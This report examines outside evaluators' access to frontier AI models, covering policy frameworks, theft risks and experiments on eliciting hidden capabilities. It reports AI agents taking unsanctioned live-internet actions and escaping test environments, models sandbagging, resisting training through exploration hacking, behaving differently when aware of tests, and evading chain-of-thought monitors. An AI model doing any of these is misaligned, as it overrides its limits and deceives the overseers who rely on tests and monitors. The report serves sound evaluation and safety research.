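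Evaluators need adequate access, information, time and other resources, including a computing budget large enough for long runs and reruns, and engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. These resources go beyond access in the narrow sense, and providing them would also reduce the resource gap.

The provisions on depth of access are looser. Companies are to provide activations, gradients and similar internals "as appropriate", and to consider the security risks of doing so. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practices, the state of the art or more innovative methods. A developer and an evaluator could accept that definition and still disagree about whether a biology test requires fine-tuning.

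Charnock and colleagues match best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. This is their own interpretation of the code, and it is stricter than the text on testing time. They treat 20 business days as the minimum a company must give, while the code offers it as an example of a period that suits most risks and methods. A company could therefore argue that a familiar test of a modest update needs only a week.

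After release, companies must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Companies can't normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These provisions would solve the problem that testers had with Fable 5, but only for the evaluators they cover. Companies set the criteria for choosing those evaluators, and models no riskier than one already assessed are again exempt.

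Signing the code is optional. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, and gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce the underlying rules. Companies that sign must report to the Commission's AI Office what access they gave evaluators, or arrange for the evaluators to report it. They have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce risk, so the most complete record of outside evaluators' access may not be public.

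AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". According to Charnock and colleagues, it also recommends sharing relevant system prompts, training information, earlier internal results and known weaknesses. It describes at least 20 business days as often necessary for substantially new systems. The standard is not legally binding and, like the EU code, lets the parties decide what access is sufficient.

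The forum recommends giving testers fine-tuning access when a model's users can fine-tune it too. This is a reasonable minimum for estimating what customers could do, but if the company never lets customers fine-tune a model, testers would miss what a thief could do with its stolen weights.

The American framework, which follows from the June 2026 executive order, is also voluntary. It sets early access at "up to 30 days", which is about as long as the EU code's 20 business days if these are calendar days. But 30 days is a maximum, so a company that gave three days would also comply. The access goes to the government, so a nonprofit such as METR still has to negotiate its own. Officials did not publish the final framework, so the public could not tell what depth of access it called for.

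The US government can also limit who uses a model before general release. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that in spring 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to share Claude Mythos Preview with another 70 organisations. The White House cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government.

### Theft and leaks

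Developers have serious reasons to be careful. A frontier model's weights are among a company's most valuable files, and a thief could run the model without its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practices at the industry body's member companies, endorses outside assessments "where appropriate" as a complement to internal ones.

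*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) gives the most systematic account of the risks of giving outside testers access. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, published the study with support from Google. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from frontier developers, and covers private evaluators of closed models but not government evaluators. Its main product is a matrix that rates how much each type of access would contribute to dangers such as theft, tampering, accidental leaks and stolen passwords. The ratings are expert judgements, which the study calls indicative.

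Every type of access carries some risk. Even ordinary querying gets a medium rating for theft, because someone can train a copy of a model on enough of its answers, a technique called distillation. Read access to the model's internals gets a high rating for theft. Write access, the ability to change those internals, is the riskiest overall.

This rating poses a problem for elicitation because the study counts fine-tuning as write access. But much of the danger the study describes comes from someone altering a model that other people later use, for instance by planting a backdoor. A developer can prevent this by letting evaluators fine-tune a separate copy on the developer's servers and deleting it afterwards. The study lists "sandboxed" fine-tuning among its controls. The copy may still be more dangerous than the released model while it exists, so the developer has to guard it closely.

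There is little public evidence of evaluators causing such harm. The study's closest example is from 2023, when Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers and the full weights leaked onto a public file-sharing network. Its other examples include a Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with stealing trade secrets, and OpenAI's allegation that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used its API for distillation. Neither involved an evaluator. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that companies disclose few incidents, so the real number could be higher. Even a small chance of the weights leaking deserves attention, because a company can't take them back.

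Trade secrets can leak even if no one steals a model's weights. Charnock and colleagues cite research that recovered details of a model's architecture from its log-probabilities, which also make testing more precise. Evaluators who work with several companies gain useful experience, but they could also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, so each developer has a reason to be guarded.

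Test results can also be dangerous to share. A full transcript of a biology test might contain instructions for working with a particular pathogen, and a report on safeguards might contain ways to get around them. Developers can redact such material or share it only with evaluators who have strong security, but small teams may struggle to meet the security requirements.

### Remedies and their limits

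Most of the proposed remedies let evaluators work with a model without holding a copy of it. Under "structured access", the weights stay on the developer's servers and the evaluator runs permitted operations through a controlled interface, such as submitting training examples or requesting the activations for a list of prompts. Someone has to build this interface, and evaluators can run only the experiments it supports.

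Evaluators can also work at the developer's offices, under escort and on the company's machines. This suits white-box tests, but it adds to the company's workload and makes the evaluators dependent on its staff and equipment. The company can screen evaluators beforehand and give them accounts that expire automatically. Hurel and colleagues consider expiry important because forgotten accounts and stolen passwords make every other risk worse.

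Secure enclaves are areas of a computer's hardware that keep data and programs hidden from the rest of the machine. In principle, an evaluator could use one to run a private test on a secret model without either side seeing the other's material. Charnock and colleagues note that current enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time, and that privacy-preserving tools in general must handle large computations more efficiently before anyone can rely on them at scale.

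Some safeguards against model theft conflict with the independence of the test. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging and reviewing evaluators' sessions, partly to catch anyone copying the model through its answers. The EU code forbids companies from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluators' express permission. Evaluators have good reason to refuse, because a developer that sees the questions could train its next model on them. Developers and evaluators could agree to log only the number and pattern of queries, but this would be less likely to catch a careful thief.

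All of this takes staff time, mostly the developer's. Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for every technical control in their list, and evaluators share responsibility for most of the procedural and contractual ones. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms, which would reduce negotiation, and one staff member to coordinate each evaluation. They also argue that the benefits of deeper access might outweigh the drawbacks, because companies often volunteer for outside assessments. This argument is weak because a company can find a week of black-box testing worthwhile without wanting to host a month of white-box work.

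Longer tests can also delay a release or force testers to work on an unfinished model. If a company hands over a checkpoint 20 business days before launch and keeps training, the results may no longer describe the model it releases. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI gave GPT-5's evaluators early checkpoints as well as the final candidates. With this approach, testers can build and debug their set-up on an early version, then spend the last days rerunning the important tests. They could still miss an ability that appears late and needs a new kind of test.

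### The danger of permissive testing

Deeper access usually means testing a model with fewer restrictions, and an unrestricted model can do damage during the test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set agents a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. To measure the models' full capabilities, it gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

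In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer rejected the code. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of noticing unusual traffic and found no evidence that they had caused harm, but it admitted that in several cases the attempts failed only because people were vigilant.

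Open internet access and disabled classifiers help testers avoid underestimating a model, so the incident counts somewhat against permissive testing. But other causes were easier to fix. Errors in some task instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope, and nobody had told it to leave real people alone. AISI had allowed internet access so agents could download tools, but it had no real-time monitoring for this evaluation.

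AISI is now adding live monitoring, checks that each task has a legitimate solution, and the finer controls on network traffic that it already used in all its other evaluations. These measures don't change the tester's access to the model, but they may make the tests less realistic, because a real attacker would have the whole internet available. Testers would have to allow for this when they estimate what such an attacker could achieve.

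Developers have had similar accidents, so the incident is a poor argument for leaving dangerous tests to them. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes that Anthropic had already admitted that agents had escaped testing environments and breached other organisations. Newer models still need careful containment. Anthropic reports that an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment, though the company rated the incident as low severity. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in Anthropic's simulations, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The company cautioned that these figures don't predict behaviour in real use.

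Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations after the July incident while it tightened containment and monitoring. In September it reportedly left AISI out of the pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so. The incident may not have been the reason. eWeek pointed out that Anthropic had let AISI test Mythos 5 even when only selected US organisations could use that model, and asked why Mythos 5.1 was different. OpenAI gave AISI access to GPT-6 Astra before its release at around the same time, so the institute evidently still had the staff and skills to test a frontier model but lacked Anthropic's permission to test Mythos 5.1.

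## Experiments on models that hide abilities

Testers who record a low score usually can't tell how much ability they missed, because nobody knows what the model can really do. Some researchers get around this by taking a model that can do a task and training it to do badly unless a secret trigger, such as a password, appears in the prompt. They call the result a password-locked model. Then they check which elicitation methods restore the performance without the password.

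The password lets them calculate the testers' error. Suppose a locked model scores 20% without the password and 60% with it. If a team that doesn't know the password raises the score to 50%, it has recovered

(50 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 75%

of the hidden performance, and it still underestimates the model by 10 points. With an ordinary model, the team would see only the rise from 20% to 50%, and might reasonably think it had finished.

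### Unlocking a model by fine-tuning

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced this design in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They worked mostly with open models of about seven billion parameters, small even then, and trained each one to imitate a much weaker model when the password was missing. The main tasks were writing programs, solving maths problems, explaining bugs in code and answering MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects. All the unlocking methods they compared needed fine-tuning access, but none required inspecting the model's internals.

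Fine-tuning on correct demonstrations worked very well. On tasks with long answers, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 did little better than four. MMLU took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information and is easier to memorise. Fine-tuning on one domain also unlocked others, even when each domain had a different password.

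Poor demonstrations were much less effective, however many the team used. Locked models trained on examples from Llama 7B, a weaker model that made frequent mistakes, scored higher than Llama 7B but often well below what they scored with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues thought this result weakened the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Even developers with full access can fail to bring out the full abilities of their own models.

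Testers who have no good demonstrations but can recognise a correct answer can try reinforcement learning. This often worked, but only if the locked model sometimes succeeded without the password, because the training can only reward good answers that the model produces. In one method, the team graded 640 attempts per round, so a model that succeeded once in 10,000 attempts would produce a correct answer in only about 6% of rounds. Reinforcement learning did poorly on maths when the locked model was imitating a model that could hardly solve any of the problems.

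A model could also avoid the rewarded answers on purpose. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Exploration Hacking*. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the training program compares several attempts at the same problem. If attempt *i* earns reward r_i and the average reward is r̄, the attempt's influence on the model depends on

r_i − r̄

When every attempt at a task fails, all attempts get the same reward and reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce. Jang and colleagues trained models to avoid successful answers on biosecurity and AI research tasks. The models resisted reinforcement learning on those tasks and kept their performance on related ones. Fine-tuning on example answers quickly recovered the hidden abilities, and monitors that read the models' chain of thought or actions could detect the behaviour.

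Jang and colleagues modelled their biosecurity experiment on OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, which relied on reinforcement learning. There is no sign that gpt-oss resisted its training, but if a model did, even a developer with every kind of access could record a score that was too low. They also found that current frontier models can reason explicitly about holding back during training if they know enough about the training, though the models seldom acted on this reasoning consistently.

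*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij et al., 2025) made a broader comparison of prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning, using multiple-choice and programming tasks. Activation steering adds a chosen pattern to a model's activations while it runs, so it requires access to the internals. In Jang and colleagues' summary, methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective. Hofstätter's team also built models with a more robust lock on their abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) reports that steering failed on these models while fine-tuning still worked, so being able to fine-tune was more useful here than having access to the internals.

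### The UK institute's auditing game

In the experiments above, the testers knew that the model was hiding something. Real evaluators don't know whether a model is hiding anything, so the UK AI Security Institute, with colleagues from the research organisation FAR.AI and from Anthropic, ran a contest that included models that hid nothing. A "red team" prepared five models, two of which hid abilities, and a "blue team" of three or four people had to work out which two. The blue team had the models' weights but no information about how the red team had trained them. It could compare each model with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model it knew to be harmless.

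Both hiding models were versions of the larger Llama 3.3 70B that imitated the small model. Cedar did this on many kinds of task, while Oak did it only on cybersecurity puzzles that require finding a hidden string of text. Two of the harmless models had odd habits meant to attract suspicion, such as switching languages in the middle of their reasoning. The third, Yew, was a copy of the small model with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked bigger than it was.

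In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, but it could not train the models. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three harmless models and wrote that it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was actually hiding abilities. Much of the error came from prompting. Even irrelevant prompts sometimes raised a harmless model's score, and Cedar gained less from prompting than some of the harmless models.

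The probes had given strong and consistent signs of deception in Cedar, but they also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives, so the blue team didn't rely on them. The team had access to evidence that would have exposed Cedar but no dependable way to interpret it. It is far from clear that a developer's staff would have done better with the same probes.

The second phase allowed fine-tuning and gave the team another 80 person-hours. Training Cedar on a single correct answer from a stronger model produced such large gains that the team raised its probability that Cedar was hiding something from 25% to 96%. The team also cleared one of the harmless models, but it no longer flagged Oak, which it had correctly flagged in the first phase. Fine-tuning Oak on other tasks did not raise its score on the puzzles, and the team ran out of time before it could train any model on the puzzles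 themselves. In the end, the team classified two of the five models correctly. In later tests, one demonstration was enough to expose Oak, and Taylor and colleagues think that more time would probably have let the team clear Yew as well.

Because the same people tested the same models twice, the result for Cedar comes closer to isolating the effect of access than most comparisons of outsiders with developers. Access may not explain all of the result, since the team also had more time in the second phase and had already spent 160 hours on the models. Some of the remaining errors came from a lack of time, but the team misjudged Yew because it lacked information. It expected more from a model of Yew's apparent size and mistook ordinary failures for sabotage. Yew's developer would have known that the failures were ordinary.

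The exercise involved ten models, including five simpler ones in a trial game, and a single blue team, so it can't provide detection rates. The team's stated probabilities are also unreliable. To win, the team had to state at least 90% confidence that each hiding model was hiding abilities, and Taylor and colleagues think it probably exaggerated its confidence.

The methods in these studies need very different kinds of access:

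| Method | Access needed | Result on models with planted hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Outputs only | Unreliable and misleading in the auditing game |
| Reading transcripts | Outputs only | Caught one of two simple models in the trial game, but missed Cedar |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers to the tested task | Fine-tuning | Recovered most or all of the hidden performance in nearly every case |
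| Fine-tuning on other tasks | Fine-tuning | Worked on Cedar but not on Oak |
| Training the model not to refuse requests | Fine-tuning | No gains in the auditing game, though it had worked in earlier studies |
| Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning and a way to grade answers | Often worked for Greenblatt and colleagues; failed on the models that Jang and colleagues trained to resist it |
| Deception probes | Activations | Gave the right signal on Cedar and false alarms on other models |
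| Activation steering | Activations, with the ability to change them | Failed on the more robust locks in *The Elicitation Game* |
| Adding random noise to the weights | Weights | Small gains, whether or not the model was hiding anything |

Fine-tuning on correct answers, the most successful of these methods, needs only grey-box access and, at least on these tasks, no unusual skill. Greenblatt and colleagues say that fine-tuning access is also enough to start using simple reinforcement learning, but that more complex behaviours may require the expertise of the big developers.

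### Revealing an ability or teaching it

A higher score after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the model had been hiding an ability, because the training may have taught it something new. Researchers disagree about Wang and colleagues' algebra experiment for the same reason. Locked models avoid part of the problem, since experimenters have seen the model show the ability when given the password. But the experimenters still have to show that a particular gain came from undoing the lock.

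Using very few examples helps to avoid teaching a model the ability being tested. A single solved programming problem can't teach a model to program, so a large gain on other problems suggests that the model could already program. This safeguard fails if one example contains the whole solution. In the auditing game, one test required a model to win or draw at tic-tac-toe against an opponent that always played the same way, so a model that copied the demonstrated game would win every time. In most cases, one demonstration raised the score to nearly 100%, even for harmless models.

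Greenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned locked models on the weak model's answers, which were no better than those the locked models already gave. Scores still rose slightly on two of the four tasks, so some of the unlocking comes from the disturbance caused by training rather than the content of the examples. These gains were small compared with those from correct demonstrations.

Another check is to give harmless models the same training. Taylor and colleagues found that training on one demonstration raised the small trusted model's score by 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. It did the same for a harmless model on graduate-level science questions, which the blue team wrongly took as continued evidence of hiding. The team had hoped that only a hiding model would improve on tasks it hadn't trained on, but the trusted model did too. These gains are welcome to an evaluator who only wants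 an accurate score, but they make it harder to tell whether the model was hiding something.

The most direct comparison is with the password score, which fine-tuning can exceed. With its password, Oak scored 13 points higher on the cybersecurity puzzles. After training on one demonstration, it scored about 36 points higher. Removing the lock can't account for the extra 23 points. The model may have learned something from the example, or the original Llama model may have had an ability that it didn't normally show. The password restores only what the red team hid, which isn't necessarily everything the model can do, so the password score is a lower bound on its ability.

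Whether an ability is hidden or must be added by training matters little to a thief with the weights, who can retrain the model, but someone who can only send prompts can at most find one that brings out a hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues designed their experiments around such hidden abilities and warn that the results provide little evidence about what heavier training or better tools could add.

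### Whether the results carry over to real models

Hiding that researchers train into a model may be easier to undo than hiding that arises naturally. Researchers usually add the lock by fine-tuning a finished model, and earlier work suggests that such changes are often superficial. To test whether the timing matters, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models on chains of simple functions, locking some from the start of training and others afterwards. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock, though the total was still small. The small total is reassuring, but the models had only 18 million parameters and the task was artificial.

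A locked model also follows a simple rule about when to do badly, whereas a model that underperformed in pursuit of a goal might adapt. It could do well on tasks that look like training, so that the training had nothing to correct, and keep underperforming elsewhere. For this reason, Taylor and colleagues regard their success with fine-tuning as uncertain evidence about such models.

In other ways, locked models may be harder to catch than real ones. The red team trained underperformance directly into Cedar and Oak, so neither had to reason about when or how to fail. A real model might have to work that out in its chain of thought, where testers could read it. In the trial game, the red team trained some models on examples produced under instructions to underperform, and one of them made obviously deliberate mistakes. The main game's red team could also practise against the kind of output-based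 detection it expected the blue team to use, and few real models will have been prepared in that way.

The results probably carry over least well to ordinary under-elicitation, where the model isn't hiding anything and the testers have a bad prompt or a clumsy scaffold. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their models to be good at the task before locking them, so the correct behaviour was easy to bring out. They expect an ability that is less prominent in a model to need many more examples. One demonstration might therefore undo deliberate hiding but do little for a model that has never learned to use the testers' tools properly.

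### Evaluation awareness and sandbagging in recent models

Real models could hide abilities without being trained to. A model would have to recognise that it was being tested (evaluation awareness) and then underperform on purpose (sandbagging). Both have occurred in recent models, although the evidence for sandbagging comes mostly from staged situations. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 sandbagged in some tests to avoid losing abilities that it needed for a long-term goal. The goals in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, strongly affected how often it behaved deceptively. These tests show that GPT-5 can sandbag when a scenario gives it a reason to, but not that it did so in ordinary capability tests.

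Evaluation awareness is hard to measure because models don't always mention it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports very few explicit remarks about being tested and treats the count as a lower bound. To look for unspoken awareness in Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a tool that converts the model's activations into short plain-language descriptions. In simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, 7.6% of the model's turns showed signs of evaluation awareness, usually without mentioning it, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. The figure was about 0.3% in ordinary coding sessions inside the company, so the tool wasn't finding awareness everywhere. Its results agreed only weakly with those of a probe, which suggests caution about the exact numbers. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5's awareness was also significant and sometimes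 unspoken.

Open models show a similar split between their internals and what they write. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) tested six of them in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. Given a test question and an ordinary chat message, a probe at each model's best layer would correctly identify the test question more than 70% of the time. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign of awareness, and the probe's score for a question barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. The test questions also differed from the chats in topic and style, so the probe may have partly detected those differences. Still, testers can't conclude that a model's internals don't distinguish tests from ordinary use just because its answers don't mention a test.

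External evaluators often can't read a model's full reasoning. *SayDo* (2026), which tests how safely models control robots, looked at single-turn runs on hazardous tasks and found signs that the model suspected a test in 19% of those with visible reasoning. Most of these runs came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose weights are public. The testers had only summaries of Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning, and these contained no such signs. The GPT models returned reasoning too rarely to support a conclusion. These figures are weak evidence of which model was most aware of being tested, because the testers could see much more of DeepSeek's reasoning.

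It is also unclear how much awareness of being tested changes what models do. DeepSeek's model acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused this difference, because the scenarios that look most like tests may also be the ones where the danger is most obvious. In one run, the model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test where the right answer was to refuse, but then carried out the dangerous instruction.

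Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes a more informative experiment, in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed thoughts about being tested, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, and when they inserted such thoughts, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Other results point to weaker effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' stated awareness of being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and one by Li and colleagues in which models were more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests.

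Li and colleagues' finding matters for the underestimation of abilities. A model that behaves better when it suspects it is being tested looks safer than it is, but its score on a hacking or chemistry test may not change. Most of the evidence on evaluation awareness concerns conduct. It shows that a model could adjust its behaviour to a test, but gives much less reason to think that such adjustment makes current capability scores too low.

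### The steering tests on Mythos Preview

Anthropic used steering to find out whether Mythos Preview would behave worse if its internal signs of awareness were weaker. The researchers collected pairs of similar prompts, one describing an agent that recognises a test and one describing an agent that doesn't. They subtracted the average activations for the second group from those for the first, which gave a direction *v* associated with awareness of tests. While the model ran, they moved its activations *h* a short way in the opposite direction:

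h′ = h − 0.1v

In this experiment, they scaled *v* so that its typical length matched that of the model's ordinary activations. Multiplying *v* by much more than 0.1 began to produce garbled or otherwise odd text. They repeated the process with directions for sensitivity to monitoring and for behaving differently when observed. As a control, they also used unrelated directions to check whether any interference at all would change the model's behavior.

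According to Anthropic, weakening the awareness directions made the model mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more. Most of the increase came from cooperation with people trying to misuse the model. The effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. Steering with unrelated directions had less effect than steering with the awareness directions. Even with steering, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it.

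The company ran these tests on an earlier version of the model and measured its conduct, not its scores on capability tests. Steering might reduce refusals in capability tests, but using a helpful-only model is simpler. Evaluators also have no known answer to check the steered result against, as they would with a password. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a closer equivalent, in which researchers trained a model to add optional labels to its Python code only during evaluations. Steering that model towards ordinary use made it add the labels less often. This suggests that steering can undo behaviour that appears only in tests, although adding labels to code is much simpler than concealing an ability.

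### The dispute over white-box access

Apollo Research argues from results like these that outside evaluators need white-box access. It is concerned about loss of control, especially with models that can deceive people and recognise tests. Such a model could seem harmless to every outside tester and behave differently after release. Its chain of thought would reveal its awareness of being tested only if the model mentioned it there. Apollo notes that Anthropic found unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases and spoken awareness in 0.8% for Mythos Preview.

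Apollo Research wants evaluators to have access to the raw chain of thought, activations, fine-tuning, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. If a developer steers its model to reduce evaluation awareness in its own tests, outsiders should be able to do the same. More generally, Apollo proposes "access parity", under which outside evaluators would get access equivalent to what the internal team used, unless the company can show that outside evaluators don't need it.

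Apollo does this kind of testing as its business, so it would benefit from the access it recommends. It also overstates the evidence when it says evaluators must assume that awareness is always present and always affects the results of black-box tests. Anthropic found no sign of awareness in 83% of the Mythos Preview turns it examined. The o3 experiment required only one thing beyond ordinary access, the ability to edit the model's reasoning text, and a developer could offer that through an interface without exposing activations.

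The case for settling for less access is stronger when the goal is to measure ability, because an evaluator who trains the model on good answers may not need to know why its first score was low. In the auditing game, the blue team had access to internals from the beginning but caught Cedar only after the team could fine-tune. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes in its review of the field that probes vary from model to model and do not generalise well across kinds of deception. A single demonstration stopped both Cedar and Oak from hiding their ability on the task it came from.

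Reading the chain of thought could also be enough to catch models that have to reason about how to underperform. Jang and colleagues' monitors detected models trained to hold back. But this argument has become weaker with newer models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag without being detected. A clean chain of thought is therefore weak evidence against sandbagging, even for a developer that can read all of it. OpenAI had set out to produce this behaviour, so the result doesn't show that Astra does it unprompted.

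Small fine-tuning runs require correct answers, which are easy to supply for exam questions and routine programming but may be impossible to supply for open-ended research, or for any task on which the model is better than the people testing it. Training on demonstrations written by another model can also disrupt a reasoning model's distinctive way of working. Testers could use reinforcement learning instead, but they would need a reliable way to grade the answers, and a model might resist the training. White-box methods would be most valuable in these cases, but the experiments so far have mostly used tasks with clear answers, so they provide little evidence that such methods would work there.

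For most capability tests, the evidence supports giving outside evaluators fine-tuning access before any other additional access. This is a smaller request than access to activations or weights, and Apollo also asks for it.

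## Experiments that add fine-tuning and better agent software

Even if a model's capabilities haven't been deliberately hidden, further training or a better scaffold can raise its score, either because the developer left some improvements unmade or because the testers started with a poor set-up. The size of that increase roughly measures how much capability evaluators miss when they can't do this work themselves.

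Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced a common way to measure such gains, as the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement. Most of the techniques they reviewed raised scores on the relevant benchmark by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and any fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They took these figures from other researchers' papers and left open how much the techniques would add when combined.

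### METR's GPT-4 agents

In March 2024, METR published an experiment that combined several techniques on one model. METR wanted to know how much safety margin to add to a test result to allow for later improvements to the model.

The test had 195 tasks in 12 families. An agent might have to repair a faulty server, copy the workings of a simple game, or keep a program running while another program tried to shut it down. The tasks were moderately easy, and METR had not used any of them while developing its agents. Question answering and reasoning made up about 60% of the weight and hacking only 2%, so this was not a test of dangerous abilities.

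METR built six GPT-4 agents. The first three had the same basic scaffold, which could run commands and Python code, but used successive versions of the model: the base model, the March 2023 release and the June 2023 update. The differences between them therefore came from OpenAI's post-training, the fine-tuning a developer does after a model has learned to predict text.

The other three agents kept the June model and improved the scaffold. METR switched to OpenAI's format for chats and tool use, then added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. For the last agent, METR fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4 on 8,947 human ratings of agents' actions. The agent proposed eight actions at every step and took the one the copy rated highest.

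With the basic scaffold, the base model succeeded on 5±2% of the tasks and the June 2023 model on 30±6%. METR's best agent reached 38±6%, but the increase from 30% to 38% was not statistically significant. OpenAI's post-training improved performance about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent.

A tester who receives the finished model already has the 25 points that OpenAI's work added, and can only miss gains from later work. Those 25 points matter mainly to testers who get an early checkpoint, before the developer has finished post-training. So although OpenAI's work added about three times as many points as METR's, the results don't necessarily favour leaving elicitation to developers. The difference also doesn't measure the teams' relative skill, because OpenAI could train the model however it liked and METR could not.

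METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's interface, which accepted example answers but did not offer reinforcement learning. The interface probably adjusted only a small part of the model, and METR thought that full access to the weights might produce substantially stronger results. METR also did not try some obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning the agent itself on human demonstrations. There might also be more easy gains on dangerous tasks, if they are further from what OpenAI had trained the model to do.

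Other weaknesses could have made the gains look too large. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so the 5% figure is probably too low. It also included some task families only after seeing a GPT-4 Turbo agent succeed on them, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents of about that strength. METR tentatively concluded that nobody can easily make a model dramatically more capable once it has been competently trained as an agent, though it still expected substantial room for improvement.

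### Better scaffolds

METR also ran GPT-4 in two open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, and it did noticeably worse in both than in METR's own basic agent.

*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) found no statistically significant difference in time horizon between these products and general-purpose scaffolds, even though Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised Claude Code and Codex for their own models. METR compared time horizons by repeatedly resampling its results. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples. With GPT-5, Codex won in 14.5% of them against METR's Triframe, which has copies of the model propose and rate several actions before each step.

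This counts against the idea that outsiders underestimate models on software tasks because they lack the developer's commercial scaffold. It is weaker evidence about whether the developer's expertise matters. Claude Code and Codex are mostly for people who check on the work as it proceeds, but METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, though there was no user to reply. METR also thought its adaptations of both products were still rough and that better prompts might improve them moderately. The scaffolds developers use for internal tests could be better still.

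In other settings, the scaffold matters more. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) gave five models the same general-assistant questions, which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Each model used three scaffolds: ReAct, one that writes a plan before acting, and one with separate planner, actor and rater roles. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's scores differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds, while GPT-5.5's differed by 6. Among the Anthropic models, the most capable one gained the most from structured scaffolds on these questions, contrary to Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds.

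The 28-point figure excludes runs that a software bug spoiled. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The bug mostly affected the structured scaffolds, so 14 is probably too low, but 28 could be too high if the bug tended to occur on the hardest questions. The ReAct agent also had a web browser, while the others had a search tool, which may explain part of the difference. The gap between the best and worst of three scores can't be negative, so random variation alone would produce a small gap like GPT-5.5's.

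Coding performance may be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds, and most differences were compatible with zero. But the number of tokens per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40. A tester with a tight token limit could therefore underestimate a model by choosing a scaffold that uses more tokens, even if that scaffold would do just as well without the limit.

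Older results show a larger effect in coding. Starace cites a forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues that put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 33% on a set of software problems with low elicitation effort and 62.2% with high effort. An evaluator who stopped at the first figure would seriously underestimate the model. Closing such a gap takes time. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original time horizon paper, and less on the rest. One engineer with a week of access couldn't match that, though several working in parallel might.

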